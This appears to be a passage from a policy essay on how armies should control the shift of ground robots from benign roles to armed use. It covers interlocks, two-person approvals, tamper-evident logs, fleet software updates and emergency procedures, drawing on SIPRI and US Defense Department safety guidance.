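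Under this combined standard, people control a platform on a benign mission only as closely as its passengers and the risk of accidents require. When the platform uses force, a person chooses or at least approves each target. Someone with the authority to refuse a change of role must also decide on each change separately. The brigade's robot would be under light rules on Monday and Tuesday. On Wednesday, an officer would have to approve the gun before the robot left the workshop, and the gunner would still have to decide on each target.

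The officer's approval can't replace the gunner's judgement, because an officer who approves a gun at eight in the morning doesn't know who will be in front of it at noon. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report from SIPRI and the Red Cross, that human involvement at an earlier stage is no substitute for control at the point of use.

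### The argument and the premise it depends on

The case for the combined standard runs like this:

1. Using force calls for strict control, and a benign mission doesn't.
2. A platform on a benign mission can't use force until somebody changes its role.
3. An army can make every role change wait for a human decision.
4. An army can therefore control benign missions lightly without the risk that a platform will start using force under the light rules.

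The argument depends mostly on its second premise. That premise is nearly certain for a robot with no gun and no mount. If a gun is already on board, the premise holds only as long as something reliably stops the gun from firing. The premise also depends on what counts as a role change, which must include fitting a detonator to a load of explosives and connecting a rescue drone's camera to a weapon.

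Gradual change is the hardest case because each update to an aiming aid may seem too small to be a change of role. The Pentagon directive's remedy of comparing each update with the version that officials last approved would also help here.

The combined standard keeps most of the task standard's savings in staff time. Suppose 2 percent of Ukraine's 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026, or 628, involved combat, and that each needed one change to an armed role and one change back. If two people spent 15 minutes on each change, the checks would take 628 person-hours. A broad capability standard that added an hour of supervision to every mission would take 31,398. Even if 10 percent of missions involved combat, the checks would take about 3,140.

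The combined standard also addresses the concern about sudden change behind the capability standard, since a robot couldn't switch from carrying stretchers to carrying guns in an afternoon unless a named person agreed. But it doesn't address how many robots could be armed, so a Russian general who wants to know how many of Ukraine's could carry guns next month would learn very little from a rule about who must sign for each one.

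### Safe on one mission, dangerous on another

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) takes a similar approach, defining a safe state as one whose risk is acceptable for the present mission and surroundings. An armed weapon is therefore unsafe while the system is carrying supplies or waiting to deploy, but safe ("except to the enemy") while the system is attacking a target. Engineers are supposed to identify dangerous combinations of mission and weapon state and design the machine so that it can't enter them.

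The guide is advisory, but a programme that departs from it must record why. Some of its recommendations are also less established than others. When the Department of Defense published the first version in 2007, its staff compared the recommendations with more than 115 policy documents and other texts. They found no policy behind twelve of the recommendations, including loading weapons as late as possible and treating an unmanned machine as unsafe until someone has verified that it is safe.

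### Separate controls and interlocks

The simplest protection is to keep the driver's controls and the gunner's controls physically apart. The brigade's robot starts out with this separation because its gun comes as a separate unit with its own console. A designer could undo it by running both sets of commands through one computer to save money. The American guide recommends separating safety-critical software from everything else, and gives the example of a ground vehicle whose stability checks run on a different processor from its self-driving software. By the same reasoning, the computer that steers the brigade's robot should have no connection to the trigger.

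An interlock is a device that blocks an action until some condition is met, like the switch that stops a microwave oven from running with its door open. For weapons on unmanned machines, the guide recommends at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent firing by itself. Firing should also require two different messages, one to arm the weapon and one to fire it. The controller should produce each message with a separate action, the messages should arrive in the right order, and they shouldn't both originate on the machine that carries the weapon. The firing circuit should have no power until the crew intends to fire.

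A second lock adds much less protection if one fault can disable both. Suppose each lock fails on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both locks will fail together once in a million trips. But if a single fault, such as a bad batch of chips, disables both locks once in 10,000 trips, that is 100 times as likely as two independent failures on the same trip. An army that buys a second lock should therefore choose one that works differently, such as a metal pin alongside an electronic switch.

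The gun should return to its unarmed state when the link fails. This restricts little with a remotely operated gun, because the gunner can't fire it without a link. The danger comes when the link returns. The guide describes a drone that receives an order to fire just before it loses contact, and recommends that the weapon go back to its planned state when contact resumes. An order to fire should also expire, since the people in front of the gun may have changed in the meantime. The lock should apply only to the gun, so that the robot can still drive itself out of danger if its crew has allowed that.

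### Two people, and a record of what they decided

A second person adds protection only if they know something that the person asking for approval doesn't. In one of the guide's examples, a controller mistakenly asks to fire on friendly troops, and a commander who has correctly identified them refuses. For a role change, an officer who knows the day's missions could sign alongside a safety officer who has inspected the robot. Two members of the same crew looking at the same screen would provide much less protection.

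Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that assigns a group of robots one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and one extra safety officer. A robot with a machine gun would need three people. The 28 armed robots that reportedly attacked near Lyman would have needed 57, assuming one weapon each. Few commanders would accept that ratio for a large attack, and Boulanin and colleagues note that too many people also make coordination inefficient. The formula is still useful as a warning against making one soldier responsible for driving, shooting and safety checks.

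Every role change should leave a record of the time, the equipment fitted, the software version and the people who approved it. The record should be tamper-evident, so that any later alteration leaves a trace. A numbered seal does this physically for a gun mount. An electronic log can do it by giving each entry a code calculated from the previous entry, so that an altered entry no longer matches the rest. The army should keep a copy outside the unit. Someone still has to inspect the robot, because the log can't reveal whether an entry was false when it was made.

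### Certifying each combination

A robot that carries stretchers safely may not be safe with a gun mounted on it, even if the gun is safe on a tripod. The American guide warns against assuming that a component proven in one system will be safe in another, and asks programmes to assess the safety-critical parts for every combination of functions. In one of its examples, removing a drone's remote-control function also removes the checks on all messages to the drone, so a corrupted message gets through and the drone fails.

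Delay between command and action is a common problem when an army arms a vehicle built to carry equipment. Mobility Engineering's *Killer Robots* reports that US Army engineers working on armed ground robots considered this delay particularly critical for guns with a high rate of fire. A radio link that is fast enough for delivering water at walking pace may therefore be too slow for a machine gun.

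An army doesn't need a new institution to certify these combinations. American joint weapons safety reviews already cover manned, semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, according to NDU Press (2017). A crew using a combination approved in advance would need only the two signatures.

### What an authorisation should contain

"Armed use approved" would be a poor authorisation, because it leaves out where, when and against whom. Boulanin and colleagues sort the controls on autonomous weapons into three kinds that could fill the gap:

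| Kind of control | What it can include | Possible entry for Wednesday's robot |
|---|---|---|
| On the weapon | Limits on targets, area, time and effects; fail-safe devices | Fire only inside the marked square, until 14:00; gun locks if the link fails |
| On the environment | Barriers, warnings, exclusion zones | No civilians seen in the square this morning; a drone checks again before the gun goes live |
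| Through the user | Supervision, training, the ability to step in | Trained gunner selects each target by live video; safety officer can stop the gun |

Boulanin and colleagues worked through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and concluded that no single combination of controls suits every situation. When one kind of control is weak, the others have to be stricter. For example, if the army can't keep civilians out of a village, it should limit the gun to a shorter time and a smaller area. They studied weapons that select targets by themselves, so their work mostly doesn't cover guns with a human gunner, but considering the same kinds of control would help any officer deciding whether to arm a robot.

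They also support changing the level of control during a mission. They suggest that, where no enemy is interfering, a weapon travelling to its target area may need less supervision than one that is armed and searching. Where an enemy may jam the link, they want planners to rely more on limits built into the weapon and on fail-safe devices. At the Ukrainian front, light supervision on the way to a position is therefore reasonable only if the gun stays locked without anyone watching it.

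### Four states of one robot

The brigade could sort its robot into four states and attach a rule to each:

| State | Who may authorise it | Supervision it needs | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapon mount | Crew leader | Enough to prevent accidents and care for any patient | That the mount and firing cable are missing |
| Mount but no weapon | Company commander approves the mount; crew leader approves each benign trip | The same | The seal on the mount, where the gun is, and what software is on board |
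| Weapon fitted and locked | Company commander and a safety officer from outside the crew | A driver, plus a gunner on call if the mission might change | The lock, the gun's power supply, the certificate for the combination, and the log |
| Weapon live | Mission commander, for a stated area and time; the gunner then arms the gun | Driver, gunner and safety officer; a person chooses or approves each target | Mostly records, after the mission |

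A robot with explosives and a fitted detonator belongs in one of the last two rows even if it has never carried a gun.

A robot's role changes when somebody fits a weapon to it. Unlocking the weapon is a separate decision, because the robot may travel for hours with it locked and never need it. The old advice to load weapons late suggests keeping the robot in the upper rows of the table as long as possible. Robots reserved for evacuation should stay in the first row.

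Disarming should be easier than arming. Any member of the crew should be able to lock the gun without asking permission, and the American guide likewise lets a system skip the usual check when the new mode is safer. But the crew should treat a robot returning from an attack as dangerous, and keep wounded soldiers off its deck, until someone has confirmed by hand that its gun is unloaded.

### A change in the middle of a mission

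Suppose the robot, with a gun fitted and locked, is taking batteries to the dugout. Halfway there, its camera shows armed men approaching the dugout. The mission commander calls the dugout to ask whether any of its soldiers are outside, then authorises the gun for 20 minutes inside a marked area. The gunner arms it and selects the targets. All this might take two or three minutes.

If no gunner is on call, the robot remains a supply robot, and its crew can only report what the camera shows. The planner must therefore judge before departure whether the mission might turn into a fight. If a wounded soldier is already on the robot's deck, the commander should refuse to enable the gun, because firing would draw return fire onto someone who can't get off.

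A gunner who has waited for hours may not be ready to judge a target in seconds. After American Patriot missile batteries hit friendly aircraft in 2003, their commander described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", according to John Hawley of the US Army Research Laboratory, quoted by Boulanin and colleagues. It would help if the gunner repeated back the permitted area, the positions of friendly troops and the time limit before the gun goes live. If another unit is taking over the robot, the American guide recommends that the first operator keep control until the second confirms receiving everything needed to run it.

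### One update for 200 robots

A software update can change a whole fleet's role without anyone touching a robot. Suppose an army has 200 robots, each making five trips a week, and a new version of the person-detection software contains a fault that appears once in 1,000 trips. The fault would appear about once every four years in a single robot, but about once a week across the fleet. The usual result is a late delivery if the software only applies the brakes, but if it helps aim guns, someone may die every few weeks before anybody finds the cause.

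The decision on the update should be split between a technical office and local commanders. The office would test the update and decide whether it affects target selection or control of a weapon. If it does, the office would treat it as a role change for every robot that would run it, and release it first to a few robots with their guns locked. A local commander would then decide whether to switch the new function on for a particular mission. Requiring 200 officers to approve the update separately would achieve little, since none of them could test it and most would sign whatever they were sent.

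Some systems have what engineers call flexible autonomy, which lets people switch autonomous functions on and off in the field without reprogramming. It would suit the local commander's part of the decision, but its safety rules are new. Fornoff (2018), in *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*, a US Army briefing, listed flexible autonomy among six areas with no meaningful safety guidance or policy. The 2021 guide filled some of that gap. It also warns that a machine that keeps learning after deployment may come to behave differently from others of its type, so a certificate for the type would no longer describe it. The machine should therefore not use newly learned behaviour that affects safety until someone has validated it.

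None of these steps protects as well as separate wiring, which would keep a bad update away from the trigger on every robot.

### No time for a second signature

Suppose Russian soldiers attack the dugout while the robot stands beside it with its gun locked, and the mission commander doesn't answer the radio. A rule that kept the gun locked until he answered could get the defenders killed, and the crew would probably ignore the rule next time.

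Before the robot leaves, the commander and the safety officer could approve using its gun to defend that dugout if an attack begins, within a set area and until a set hour. The gunner could then unlock the gun at once and would still select every target. The limits must restrict the crew, because an approval for any place at any time would permit everything. The 2007 American guide acknowledged that some users would want weapons ready to fire as soon as possible, and advised designers to learn about such plans early enough to make them safe.

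If nobody foresaw an attack, the gunner and the driver could unlock the gun together and report it within a day to an officer from outside the unit. The army should count these emergencies. If a battalion reported 30 of its 40 role changes in a month as emergencies, either its planners would be missing obvious dangers or its crews would be avoiding the normal procedure.

A person must make every change to an armed role, even in an emergency. Hepworth and colleagues describe a fictional robot that is evacuating a wounded soldier, with orders to notify its commander of any change of route that adds more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 percent. The robot's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it afterwards. Software may be allowed to exceed a route limit in this way, because waiting for an answer could do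 more harm than the detour. But later approval would be worthless if a robot had armed its own gun and shot a farmer.

### Locks that outsiders can't see

Critics can object that this depends on locks that nobody outside the army can check. An inspector can see whether a robot has a gun but not whether software has locked it, and a successful test would prove only that the lock worked that day.

This objection is largely right about the last two rows of the table. The first two rows depend on missing parts, so an inspector could check them much as Russian inspectors checked for missing switches and connectors on converted American bombers. An inspector who can get close could also see a metal pin or a disconnected power cable. But an inspector usually cannot tell from a distance whether a gun is locked or live, and its state can change in a second. A treaty between enemies should therefore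 count every robot with a gun fitted as armed, even if its owner says the gun is locked.

The objection is weaker inside an army, where reviewers can open the robot, compare its software with the version they tested, and read the log. They can also follow published methods, including NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016). Their main difficulty is time, since an army with more than 22,000 robots can inspect only some of them closely. Surprise checks on a random sample would catch widespread neglect but could easily miss one careless crew.

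### Procedure in a long war

Procedures also erode during war. After fifty uneventful role changes, the safety officer may sign without walking over to the robot. A two-person rule could then weaken almost unnoticed, as Bode and Watts say human control over air-defence systems did.

Written rules can become weaker even in peacetime. The operator "must" be able to abort a mission in Fornoff's slides, but only "should" be able to, "if appropriate and feasible", in the 2021 guide. The softer wording may just reflect the fact that nobody can abort a mission when the link is lost, but a crew in a hurry could interpret it as allowing more than that.

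The best safeguard relies on equipment more than on paperwork, as American safety guidance recommends. When an officer is tired, a gun that physically can't fire until two people have each turned a key is more reliable than a form with two signatures. The check also has to be quick, because crews will accept a step that takes a minute but will look for ways to avoid one that takes an hour.

Soldiers also have to trust the lock to open. If it stuck once in every 50 armed missions, 628 missions a month would produce about a dozen failures, some of them under fire. Crews would hear about them within days and want the locks removed. Engineers should therefore test whether the lock releases the gun reliably as thoroughly as they test whether it holds, in mud and frost and with gloves on.
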